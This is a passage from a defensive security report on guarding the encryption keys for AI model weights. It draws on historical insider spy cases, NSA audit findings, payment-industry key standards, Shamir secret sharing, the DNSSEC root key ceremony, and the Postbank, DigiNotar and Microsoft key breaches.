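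Hernandez credits the Army's audits with reducing the risk from insiders, but gives no figures on thefts caught or prevented. Good evidence would be hard to get, because a deterred theft leaves no trace. A low number of known thefts could mean that the controls deter theft or that they fail to detect it.

To be deterred, a potential thief would have to expect the theft to leave a trace, someone to notice it in time, and the punishment to outweigh the reward. Someone who plans to copy a key outside the loader has little reason to expect a trace. Someone who has watched colleagues fill in inventories carelessly may doubt that anyone would notice. Punishment may not worry a spy who intends to leave the country, or a person whom a foreign state is threatening with something worse.

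Logging therefore probably deters an opportunist much more than a recruited insider. It probably deters the account manager least, and trusted custodians have sold military keys for years. The manager knows the date of the next audit, may review the loaders' trails personally, and understands better than anyone else in the unit what those trails leave out. A company can't remove the manager's knowledge of those gaps, but it can give the reviews to someone else and keep audit dates secret.

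## Where has military key custody failed against insiders?

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1967. No inventory or audit exposed him before the FBI arrested him in 1985. The other best-known thieves of American military keys also had authorised access, and checks on the keys did not catch them either. These cases probably make key custody look worse than it is, because thefts that an inventory stops early seldom become public. Most of them also involved keys on paper or card, so they are good evidence about how the military chose and supervised custodians, but much weaker evidence about electronic loaders.

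### John Walker

In October 1967, Walker was a chief warrant officer and watch officer at the Atlantic Fleet's submarine force headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. According to USNI News (2014), he photocopied a document there, put the copy in his pocket, and drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington the next day. He held a top secret clearance, had access to cryptographic material, and was close to bankruptcy. The Week (2014) reports that his friends knew he was unhappy and erratic, but the Navy did not.

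Laura Heath, a US Army major, wrote her 2005 master's thesis on the Fleet Broadcasting System, which carried the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea and was one of the systems Walker compromised. She asked why it was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone" (quoted in Schneier, *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*). She concluded that background investigations were cursory, often late and based on hunches (*Master's thesis analysis of spy case*, blog post, 2005). Far too many people had access to keys, and so many organisations shared responsibility for security that gaps opened between them. She also found that the audits could not detect illicit copying "even in theory".

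More diligent auditors could not have fixed that last problem, because after Walker copied a key list, the original was still in the safe with the right serial number and number of pages. On today's schedule of six-monthly inventories, there would have been about 35 between his first theft and his arrest. If each had a 10% chance of exposing the thefts, his chance of getting past all 35 would have been only 2.5%. Even with a 2% chance per inventory, discovery would have been about as likely as not. The actual chance per inventory was probably close to zero.

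A former member of the Navy's cryptologic branch, commenting on Schneier (2005), wrote that a colleague remembered communications with the KW-7 cipher machine quite differently from Heath. The commenter guessed that this was because their branch carried especially sensitive intelligence, while Heath was writing about the ordinary fleet broadcast. If that branch also guarded its keys more strictly, the Navy knew how to protect keys better but did not do so everywhere.

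Changing keys every day did not help the Navy much either. The Week's *The quiet death of America's worst spy* explains that the NSA had no way to deliver new keys daily and could not yet send them by radio. Officers like Walker therefore received months of keys in advance and distributed them to the fleet. Each key exposed only one day's messages, but someone who copied the whole stock could read messages for months to come. A short cryptoperiod gives little protection if future keys are in the same safe as the current one. An AI company that replaces its data key every quarter should not put a year's keys in the loader at once.

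### Jerry Whitworth

When Walker retired from the Navy, his friend Jerry Whitworth, who was still serving, kept up the supply. Whitworth was a radioman who reached the rank of senior chief and retired in 1983 after 21 years. According to the indictment, quoted in the press report *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open*, he had trained in virtually all aspects of naval communications. His postings at sea and ashore gave him access to the cards and lists that set each day's keys. The government said he received more than $332,000. That is less than half a per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. Even after adjusting for inflation, bribing one custodian would cost far less than training a model.

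Radiomen, officers and intelligence officials testified at Whitworth's trial that the Navy repeatedly drilled all its radiomen on keeping code material from the Soviets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Knew He Was Aiding Soviets, Prosecutor Insists*. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy’s Long Sentence Upheld* reports that Whitworth admitted stealing cryptographic information but denied knowing where it went. A jury convicted him on twelve counts. Judge Boochever's opinion upholding the conviction dates the alleged sales from 1975 to 1984. Whitworth was sentenced to 365 years, with no parole for 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Radioman’s Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld*. Neither the training nor the threat of prison stopped Whitworth, who had probably seen that copying left no trace.

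The warnings that reached the authorities came from people who knew about the spying. In 1984, someone calling himself RUS wrote to the FBI, hinting that he had betrayed his country and was deciding whether to betray a friend. *Spy Ring the Untold Story of the Walker Case*, a press account, reports that the government alleged RUS was Whitworth. Walker's wife, Barbara, turned him in. The FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, about 17 and a half years after his visit to the embassy and roughly a decade after Whitworth joined him.

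*Ultra and the Walker Case*, an article in the CIA's archive, says the Walker spy ring enabled the Soviet Union to decipher secure US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984. *Whitworth Receives 365 Years for Spying*, a report on the sentencing, cites a Justice Department affidavit for the figure of about a million deciphered messages, which would be more than 150 a day. Part of the affidavit relied on Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB defector repeating what a senior colleague had told him, so the scale of the deciphering is less certain than the fact of the theft.

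The military tightened custody after the arrests. Two-person integrity for top secret keys and random polygraph tests for people with access to classified cryptographic material largely date from the following years. Electronic keys also gradually replaced most paper ones. The polygraph tests are meant to check custodians' loyalty, and the two-person rule is meant to limit their opportunity to copy keys, but neither makes an inventory better at detecting a key that has been copied.

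### Christopher Boyce and Joseph Helmich

In his early twenties, Christopher Boyce worked in a code vault in California where the contractor TRW handled secret messages about intelligence satellites. Only a few cleared employees could enter. Starting in 1975, Boyce took key material and documents from TRW, and his childhood friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold them to Soviet officials in Mexico City. Boyce was convicted of multiple offences arising from this conspiracy and appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (*U.S. v. Boyce*, 1979).

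The vault kept outsiders away from the keys, but the people inside did not watch each other closely. Boyce later told a Senate subcommittee that staff drank there during working hours. The thefts lasted less than two years, until Mexican police, who were not looking for a key thief, arrested Lee outside the Soviet embassy in January 1977. The case showed that a cleared junior employee could sell keys from a guarded room, but it did not lead the Navy to Walker and Whitworth, who continued for about another eight years.

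Joseph Helmich, an Army warrant officer, looked after cryptographic material in Paris and later in North Carolina. A 1989 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine dates his sale of information about a code machine to 1963. Helmich was badly in debt, and the Soviets paid well. The Army became suspicious within about a year because he was living beyond his means, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1981. Suspicion is of limited use if the employer cannot establish what a custodian copied.

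Helmich's case also shows why a company cannot consider each theft in isolation, since a buyer can combine material from different sources. The armed services had correctly assumed that a captured cipher machine would be useless without its keys, but the Soviets had both a working KW-7 and the keys Walker sold them. He also supplied the machine's schematics.

The same could happen with model weights. A storage administrator could sell a copy of an encrypted backup, and two years later a key custodian could sell the key that decrypts it. Neither seller would need to know that the other exists. Because their jobs are separate, a buyer must still corrupt two people, but can do so one at a time.

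### Which thefts would an encrypted load have prevented?

The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Case Jury Gets Look at Military Secrets Scrambler* describes how an NSA witness named Earl Clark showed the jury at Whitworth's trial the cipher machine, a box with plugs, dials and a slot for key cards. A radioman had to handle a readable card to do his job, and anyone who could put the card in the slot could also photograph it.

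With benign fill, that radioman would never have held anything readable. How much difference this would have made depends on the thief's job.

| Insider | What he could copy | Effect of keeping keys encrypted until inside the end unit |
|---|---|---|
| Whitworth, as a radioman | Key cards and lists he used at work | Leaves him no readable key to copy |
| Walker, as an officer who distributed keys | Months of future keys | Stops simple copying, but not misuse of the keys that protect them |
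| Boyce | Key material and documents in the vault | Protects the keys but not the documents |
| Helmich | Key lists and technical details of the machine | Protects the keys but not the machine's design |

Walker is the hard case because an account manager who can load the transfer key into a second loader, or request red (unencrypted) output, can still steal an operational key. This takes more effort than photographing a page and should leave an audit trail entry, but a custodian who supplied many ships could probably have hidden some extra transfers among the genuine ones.

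An early electronic loader might even have made theft easier. The KYK-13 came into use in 1976, while Whitworth was still supplying Walker. A thief with a spare KYK-13 could have copied the keys onto it quickly and without a camera, apparently leaving no record. The benefit therefore comes from encrypting the key and logging its use, rather than from replacing paper with electronics.

Key custody controls do not protect information once the system has decrypted it. Boyce, for example, sold documents as well as keys. Similarly, an insider at an AI company could copy the weights from a machine that is running the model.

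Walker needed new keys for each new period, so he and Whitworth had to steal repeatedly, and each theft over 17 years gave the Navy another chance to notice. A thief of model weights may need only one key, once, so an AI company needs controls that stop the first copy.

### The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

Edward Snowden stole documents rather than keys, but his access resembled that of a data centre's administrators. As an NSA contractor in Hawaii, he took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, and newspapers began publishing them in June 2013. General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, responded with a two-person rule for data centres and equipment rooms. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) explains that the rule was meant to prevent anyone from reaching sensitive information without another employee's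 approval.

The NSA's attempt is probably the best public test of whether a capable organisation can impose such a rule on itself, because the agency had the expertise and had just suffered one of the largest leaks in its history. It drew up 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34.

Inspectors from the US Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General then checked seven of the 40, chosen because they posed the highest risk. Their report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), has been released with many passages blacked out. They found that the NSA had effectively carried out two of the seven, only partly carried out two more, including the two-person rule, and failed to carry out the other three effectively.

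The inspectors visited four sites and found server racks and other equipment unlocked at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. A second person at the door does not help much if someone inside can open any rack unobserved. The inspectors also found that the NSA had no guidance on "key management", which in context probably means the metal keys to the racks rather than cryptographic keys. The lack of guidance is still relevant to a key loader, because someone who can open the rack may be able to tamper with the equipment that receives the key.

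The NSA's efforts to reduce the number of users with privileged access, the higher level of access that administrators need, went worse. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many people had this access. Officials said they had kept the figure in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. They removed privileges from some users and made them reapply. They then counted the users who had access after this purge and reported a reduction, although the number rose steadily from that point.

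Something similar happened with data transfer agents, the people allowed to move data on removable media such as USB drives. The NSA's list of them had been corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials made everyone apply again, then claimed a reduction because the number of requests was lower than an earlier estimate, which they could not support. The number of agents then grew over the next 12 months. An AI company might easily make the same mistake with the people who can unwrap a data key, because it cannot show that it has reduced their number without a reliable starting count.

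The NSA agreed with the recommendations but disputed the tone of these findings. It called its progress "a good news story" and argued that it had acted quickly because the risk was urgent. The DoD Office of Inspector General accepted that the situation had been fluid but replied that the agency should still have planned how to tell whether the measures worked. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) notes that the NSA did introduce tiers of administrators and take privileged access from some of them, so the controls did improve, although the reported completion dates were too early.

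In July 2018, the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented the two-person rule, and the related recommendation was still open a year later, according to Nextgov's *NSA Isn’t Always Following Its Own Cybersecurity Policies, Watchdog Says* (2019). The problem was again among the significant outstanding findings in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021), more than eight years after the leak. That report covers 57 inspections of NSA field sites between August 2014 and December 2020 but does not give the number of sites where the rule had lapsed, so the finding could reflect widespread neglect or persistent problems at a few sites.

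Staffing may be part of the explanation. The same report found that the agency had too few people to carry out two-person validations consistently in a different programme, which selects surveillance targets. An audit found that the agency's security and counterintelligence staff could not account for 46% of the paper forms recording items confiscated from visitors and employees. The forms passed through several offices. Both failures were in ordinary administration, and most key custody consists of the same kind of work.

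A later DoD review, the Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), is less informative because almost all of it is secret. According to one legible heading, the NSA performed fewer inspections after it began a follow-up security campaign. The inspections were part of a programme that appears to cover random searches at entrances and exits. The figures and the explanation are blacked out. Staff may have been neglecting the inspections, or the agency may have moved the work elsewhere. Neglect is somewhat more likely, because the review also recommends more random inspections at the riskiest locations.

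### What inspectors have published about loaders

The NSA's data centres are not COMSEC accounts, and the military may guard its keys better than its servers. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Handling, Controlling, and Accounting of Controlled Cryptographic Items* (2024) provides some support for this. Controlled cryptographic items are a category of unclassified encryption equipment that generally includes key loaders when they hold no keys. Inspectors found that all seven of the department's central offices of record complied with the rules, and they made no recommendations.

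The inspection does not rule out missing loaders. The inspectors reviewed policies and interviewed staff at all seven offices, but saw storage and shipping locations under only three of them, in South Korea and Hawaii. An office can follow every rule and still receive reports of lost equipment, because the rules require losses to be reported. The inspectors collected data on inventories and incidents but published none of it, because the offices concerned judged that the full evaluation contained too much sensitive information.

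The lack of public loss figures matters because SNC has delivered roughly 400,000 loaders. If one in 10,000 disappeared each year, up to 40 would be lost annually, and the public might not hear of any of them. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the real number is closer to zero or to several hundred, how many loaders were stolen rather than left behind in a vehicle, or whether anyone sold one.

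Published reports from inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and the armed services also do not appear to include counts of unreviewed audit trails or lapses in two-person integrity in COMSEC accounts. The U.S. Navy probably has some of these figures, because it requires units to report violations of the two-person rule and its manual has separate chapters on security incidents and on practices dangerous to security. Hernandez's list of common audit failings is the most specific public evidence for the Army, but it gives no frequencies.

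Audits of similar equipment have had worse results. According to Military Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024), DoD inspectors found that US European Command, two parts of Special Operations Command and the department's IT agency did not keep accurate inventories of their classified mobile devices. Like key loaders, these devices are small, portable and sensitive, and the organisations had plenty of experience with classified equipment. However, COMSEC accounts have stricter rules for counting key loaders.

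Even a full COMSEC audit would miss keys being copied, as Walker did. NIST's *COMSEC account audit* defines the audit as a review of procedures, a sighting of every top secret key, and a random sample of everything else. Sighting includes electronic keys and those issued to users, but it can't show whether anyone has copied them. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that electronic key theft is rare.

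### Recurring causes

Custodians and other trusted staff committed most of these thefts, and money was a common motive. Walker was nearly bankrupt and Helmich was in debt. Boyce wanted the payments but was also disillusioned with his government, and some spies have enjoyed the risk. Financial checks would catch some thieves and miss others. Someone also has to act on the findings, and nobody did for 17 years after the Army first noticed Helmich's spending. An AI company is less able than the military to investigate its staff, because it can't polygraph them freely or look into their bank accounts. But it can give families and colleagues an easy way to report a concern, since a relative exposed Walker when the Navy's own checks had not.

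Collusion was also common. Walker's ring included his friend, his brother and his son, while Boyce relied on Lee to deal with the Soviets. These cases show that a thief can find help among friends and relatives, but not that two-person rules fail, because none of these accomplices is known to have been the second person under such a rule. In the earlier example, four custodians were split into two pairs, and each pair held one of a safe's two combinations. If each custodian had a 2% chance of being dishonest and all acted independently, the risk of theft was about 0.16%. If a dishonest custodian in one pair also has a 10% chance of recruiting someone from the other, the risk rises to about 0.9%. That is still far below the 8% risk if any one of the four could act alone, so the rule remains worthwhile. A company can make recruitment less likely by choosing custodians who don't work in the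 same team or socialise together.

A company could most easily overlook one cause of failure, a check that exists only on paper. By his own account, Walker forged the record of a background reinvestigation that was supposed to happen every five years. NSA officials, who were not trying to steal anything, reported some security measures as complete when they were only partly done, and sometimes wrote the internal report on a measure after declaring it finished. An outsider may be unable to tell a forged or premature check from a real one. A company that relies on a key loader should have someone other than its custodians test the controls, for example by trying to load a key alone or by leaving an unexplained entry in the audit trail to see whether the reviewer asks about it.

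## What do banks, certificate authorities and key ceremonies show?

An AI company would probably buy a commercial key loader rather than a military one. Commercial loaders are common in card payments, where banks have to load secret keys into cash machines and shop terminals. Some payment rules are stricter than the Army's about what one person may hold, and the operators of the internet's root key go further by requiring outsiders' help to use it. But the loader may seldom be the weakest point. At South Africa's Postbank, the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar, and Microsoft, someone obtained a key, or the use of one, and as far as anyone knows they did so without attacking a loader.

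### How payment companies load keys

The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which the large card companies set up, writes the security rules for card payments. Its standard for HSMs also covers key-loading devices, according to PCI SSC's *PTS Hardware Security Module (HSM)*. The version history in PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Modular Security Requirements* (2021) dates the loader requirements to June 2016. In May 2026, PCI SSC issued a fifth version of the standard that covers cloud services and ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. An AI company can therefore look for a loader that meets a published standard, but would still have to check that the loader works with 256-bit keys and the company's own encryption units.

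A separate standard, PCI PIN, covers how people handle the keys that protect customers' PINs. It relies on dual control, which means no one can complete an operation alone. This resembles the military's two-person integrity, except that the second person normally has to supply something the equipment needs, such as a password or smartcard, rather than only watch.

The difference matters when somebody carries a loader between sites. A soldier with an SKL, its ignition key and the password can unlock it alone. Securitm's *PIN Security Requirements*, a copy of the payment rules, covers devices that are unlocked with two "enablers". Auditors must check the transport records for evidence that no one person had access to the device and both enablers. An AI company could copy this arrangement cheaply by having one custodian carry the loader and two others carry the enablers.

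The payment industry has also tried to stop using red (readable) keys. ATM Marketplace's *PCI SSC updates PIN security standard* (2018) reported that PCI SSC would phase out the loading of readable keys from ordinary PCs, and later all injection of readable keys into payment devices. The change has been gradual. In January 2021, PCI SSC's *PCI PTS PIN Security Requirements FAQs* (2021) still mentioned the secure room required for loading readable keys.

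The same FAQ treats an AES key encrypted under TDES, an older and much weaker cipher, as if it were readable. Staff may load such a key only over a direct cable in a secure room. An encrypted key is only as safe as the key that encrypts it, so wrapping a 256-bit data key under something weaker gives a company only the weaker protection.

Another payment rule, that each terminal must have its own keys, would help an AI company less than it helps a bank. Securitm quotes the requirement that disclosing the key in one device must not help anyone work out the key in another, so a thief who breaks into one shop's terminal can't read PINs from the next shop. But if a company runs the same model in five data centres, a thief needs the key and the encrypted file from only one of them. Separate keys would help the company identify which site leaked, but they wouldn't make the leak less serious.

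These rules are changing. usd, a company that audits payment security, reports in its post *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026) that the council published a new standard for running key management in September 2026. According to usd, the standard does not replace PCI PIN, and nobody can be certified under it yet. However, jcmunera, in *PCI 2025 Annual Report*, interprets the council's plans as eventually merging PCI PIN into the new standard. Both could be right if the merger comes later. usd also thinks payment breaches rarely result from weak algorithms, and much more often from unclear responsibilities and poor records. That fits the military cases, although usd gives no figures and sells help with these problems.

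### Splitting a key so that one part is useless

PCI DSS, the council's general standard for businesses that handle card data, requires split knowledge as well as dual control when staff handle readable keys by hand. WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard, includes a note that simply cutting a key in two does not comply. If a company cuts a 128-bit key in half, each custodian has only 64 bits left to guess, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possibilities. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about seven months. With a 256-bit key, each custodian would still know half the key, but the remaining 128 bits would be far too many to guess.

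A better method gives each custodian a part as long as the whole key. One part is a random string *A*, and the other is *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, where *K* is the key and ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Combining the parts with XOR returns the key, so *A* ⊕ *B* = *K*. If the key is 1011 and *A* is 0110, then *B* is 1101. Someone who has only *B* learns nothing about the key, because each of the 16 possible values of *A* would give a different key and all 16 are equally likely.

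The method works for any number of parts, but every custodian has to supply theirs. If one of them loses a part, the key can't be recovered.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme that removes this weakness. Any *k* of *n* custodians can rebuild the key, while *k* − 1 of them learn nothing. The idea is that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and so on. The company picks a prime number *p* larger than any possible key, chooses random numbers *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, and forms the polynomial:

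*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + … + *a*<sub>*k*−1</sub>*x*<sup>*k*−1</sup> (mod *p*)

Here "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Custodian number *i* receives the value *f*(*i*), and the key is *f*(0). Any *k* custodians with points (*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*) can recover it:

*K* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *y<sub>i</sub>* Π<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *x<sub>j</sub>* / (*x<sub>j</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*) (mod *p*)

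In a small example, *p* = 11, the key is 7, there are five custodians and *k* = 2. If the random number is 3, then *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, and the five shares are 10, 2, 5, 8 and 0. Custodians 1 and 3 have the points (1, 10) and (3, 5). The formula gives 10 × 3/2 − 5 × 1/2 = 25/2, which equals 7 in this arithmetic because 2 × 7 and 25 both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. Custodian 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the 11 possible keys has one line that passes through (1, 10).

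Securitm's copy of an earlier version of PCI DSS accepts key shares that follow ISO 19592, an international standard for secret sharing. It also accepts key parts generated inside a secure device such as an HSM. Someone who prepared the parts on an ordinary computer instead could know the whole key before splitting it.

The same problem returns when the custodians combine their shares. If they type them into a server, its administrator can copy the complete key. They should combine the shares only inside the HSM or encryption unit. Alternatively, the key can stay in an HSM that unlocks only when enough custodians present their smartcards, so nobody has to rebuild the key outside the hardware.

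### How many custodians should it take?

Suppose each of *n* custodians is corrupt with probability *p* (now a probability, not a prime), independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* are corrupt is:

Σ<sub>*j*=*k*</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *j*) *p*<sup>*j*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. If each of five custodians has a 0.01 probability of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 4.9%, and the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.1%. Requiring a second custodian therefore makes theft about fifty times less likely.

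The weak assumption is again that custodians act independently, since they can share a grievance or recruit friends, as John Walker did. A foreign state that wants the key will also deliberately seek out as many custodians as it needs.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that a common cause, such as a state targeting the whole group, gives each custodian a 50% chance of cooperating. The ordinary risk of corruption is slightly lower, so that each custodian's overall chance of cooperating is still 1%. The last column of the table assumes that each custodian is available on 90% of days.

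| Custodians needed, out of five | Enough are corrupt, if independent | Enough are corrupt, with a common cause | Too few are available on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.098% | 0.24% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.000005% | 0.04% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.006% | 41% |

Requiring three custodians instead of two reduces the risk about a hundredfold if they are independent, but by only slightly more than half with the common cause. The probabilities are invented, but the pattern would hold for any common cause strong enough to sway several people at once. A company should therefore worry at least as much about who the custodians are as about how many it requires.

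Availability falls quickly as more shares are required. Requiring all five would block about 40% of loads unless the company arranged them in advance. Absences only delay a load, but losing shares can make the key permanently unrecoverable. If each share had a 5% chance of being lost before the company replaced it, a five-of-five scheme would have about a 23% chance of losing the key, compared with about 0.1% for three of five. For a company that schedules its loads, three of five seems reasonable.

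### The ceremony for the internet's root key

DNSSEC uses digital signatures to let computers check that the answer to an internet address lookup is genuine. The signatures form a chain, and the key at the top is the root key-signing key (KSK). IANA coordinates internet names and numbers, and its *KSK Key Management Policy* requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate any HSM that contains the current key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to IANA's operator, its parent ICANN, or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. This addresses the independence problem, because the officers don't share a boss who could pressure them all.

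The HSM has no network connection, so people must gather around it whenever it signs anything. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* notes that this happens every quarter and that IANA streams it live. In the original design, described in Schlyter's *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (2010), the administrator who runs the ceremony could enter the outer three security tiers alone but needed a witness as escort in the inner two. According to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*, two controllers open the room's two safes, and three Crypto Officers then take smartcards from deposit boxes in one of them. Each box has two locks, and the administrator holds one key and the officer the other. The three cards together activate the HSM, which signs the keys that Verisign will use for everyday signing.

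After the ceremony, IANA publishes the script, audit logs and photographs, according to its *DNSSEC Information*, and outside auditors certify the controls. Because these records are public, many more people could notice and challenge a departure from the script than the few experts who can check a military account.

The script also addresses a risk missing from the table. Three honest custodians can unlock an HSM for a dishonest operator, who then enters a different command. Custodians can guard against this only if they know what the operator should type and can see the screen.

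Key ceremonies also need precautions against people or keys being unavailable. If each of the seven officers is free on 90% of days, fewer than three will be free on only about 0.02% of days. Even so, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) has separate procedures for replacing officers and for handling deposit-box keys that are unavailable or disclosed. A different group of seven people holds shares for disaster recovery, and BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports that five of them must take part. The higher threshold makes sense because recovery should almost never be necessary, so a delay would matter less.

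An AI company could imitate most of this. It could ask a board member, an outside auditor and someone from another institution to hold smartcards, because a card alone reveals nothing about the key. It might not want to broadcast the ceremony, but it could give a recording to its auditor.

However, the root ceremony guards a signing key, which produces signatures that anyone may see and check, whereas a decryption key produces what the company wants to hide. The ceremony also covers only the top of the chain, since Verisign uses the lower keys between ceremonies without gathering seven outsiders. Likewise, a ceremony would suit the root key or key-encryption key for model weights, but staff could hardly repeat it every time a server restarts.

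### Postbank: a master key on paper

Postbank, the banking division of South Africa's Post Office, had to replace 12 million bank cards after employees apparently stole its master key. The public account comes mainly from internal bank reports leaked to the country's Sunday Times newspaper. Schneier (2020), in *Bank Card "Master Key" Stolen*, quotes the newspaper's finding that someone printed the key unencrypted at the bank's old data centre in Pretoria. The Paypers' *PostaBank replaces 12 mln bankcards after data breach* (2020) dates the printing to December 2018 and adds that the key seems to have been exposed in July 2018, while the bank was moving data centres.

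The thieves used the key for more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions between March and December 2019, according to FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key*. Packet Storm's *South African bank to replace 12m cards after employees stole master key* reports that they stole more than $3.2 million. Bîzgă, writing for the security company Bitdefender, puts the cost of new cards at $58.7 million, about 18 times as much. She also reports that in September 2019 South Africa's central bank set an 18-month deadline for replacing the cards. The fraud continued for about three months after that, probably because so many cards depended on one key.

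If the leaked reports are right, even a perfect loader would not have protected Postbank's key, because other equipment could still output the whole key. As a precaution against this, PCI SSC's *Modifications to PCI PIN Security Requirements* (2018), published four months before the printing, required printers for key components to be off the network, in a secure room and under dual control. A component is only one part of a split key, so a thief who stole one printout would have learned nothing useful, but Postbank's printout apparently contained the whole key.

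The timing also matters for AI companies, because moving to a new data centre is one of the few legitimate reasons to take a root key out of its hardware. Staff are also likely to be busy and working around unfamiliar equipment. A company should supervise such a move at least as strictly as the first load. It would also have less warning of a theft than Postbank had. Postbank could see strange transactions in its own accounts, but a thief can run stolen weights where the owner can't see them.

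### DigiNotar: an intruder used keys that stayed in the hardware

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that issues the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. It kept its signing keys in HSMs inside a physically well-protected room, but in the summer of 2011 an outside intruder issued at least 531 false certificates in its name. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes an investigation of the break-in carried out for the Dutch government.

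The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June and reached the certificate servers on 1 July. Those servers could request signatures from an HSM, so the intruder did not need to steal a key. The first false certificate appeared on 10 July. Someone then used a false Google certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

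Issuing a false certificate still required the right key to be active in the HSM, and staff activated keys with smartcards. Some keys seem to have been active all the time, because the servers used them to sign lists of cancelled certificates automatically. When fetching a card would interrupt an automatic process, staff are often tempted to leave the card in or the key switched on, which makes the physical control useless.

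DigiNotar could not establish which other keys the intruder had used. It had no records of when staff had inserted the cards. The HSM's log was lost whenever someone switched the machine off, and DigiNotar had not followed the maker's advice to send the log to a separate server. The certificate software kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering. They could clear only one certificate authority, whose smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. They noted that an offline record of when the cards were present could have helped to clear others.

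The DigiNotar breach is good evidence for using a physical device kept off the network, though it relies on DigiNotar's own account of the vault. It is equally good evidence that storing a key securely does not prevent its misuse. An insider who administers a server with permission to request data keys would be in much the same position as the intruder. DigiNotar revoked the certificates, but an AI company would have no equivalent remedy.

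### Storm-0558: nobody knows how the key got out

In May and June 2023, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

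Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced the theft to a crash in April 2021, which supposedly left the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory. Staff then moved the dump to a less protected network, where the group had compromised an engineer's account. In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key, but it still called "operational errors" its leading hypothesis. A later retrospective, BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure*, says that how the key got out remains unknown.

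One of Microsoft's 46 hypotheses was that an insider stole the key while creating it, but the company lacked the logs to determine what happened. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years longer. For a key created in 2016 and cancelled in 2023, that would mean keeping the earliest logs for about nine years, until at least 2025. The Navy's 60-day minimum for some locally generated keys is far shorter.

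The board also recommended keeping keys in isolated systems, with dedicated HSMs where feasible. If a key never leaves an HSM, a crash on another machine cannot expose it. The board accepted that ordinary HSMs may not handle the load at the largest scale, but an AI company unwraps keys far less often than Microsoft signs logins, so scale is a weaker reason for it not to use them.

Microsoft had intended to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It replaced these keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether that year after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. Staff had no alarm to alert them to the key's age, so it still worked in 2023. This is a serious risk for any company that plans to carry keys to a data centre by hand, because managers may stop changing keys if a load takes the service down. A company can reduce that risk by trying each new key on a spare encryption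 unit and keeping the old unit running until the new one works.

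## How could a key loader fit into an AI data centre?

A key loader would be most useful at the top of the chain of keys, where someone has to put a root key into a few HSMs. It would be a poor way to supply keys to the thousands of machines that run a model, because they restart too often for people to visit each one. Official guidance already recommends HSMs and two-person rules for model weights, but neither the NSA's guidance on deploying AI nor the draft standard for SL5, RAND's top security level, mentions such a device, so a company that wants one will have to decide for itself where to use it.

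### What do governments and standards bodies recommend?

The most direct official advice is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the NSA and six other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". For archived models, they advise keeping the keys in an HSM or a secure vault, so that nobody can reach both the keys and the encrypted model in one place. They also recommend limiting access to the weights to certain privileged users working under two-person rules, and erasing keys irretrievably at the end of any process that exposes them.

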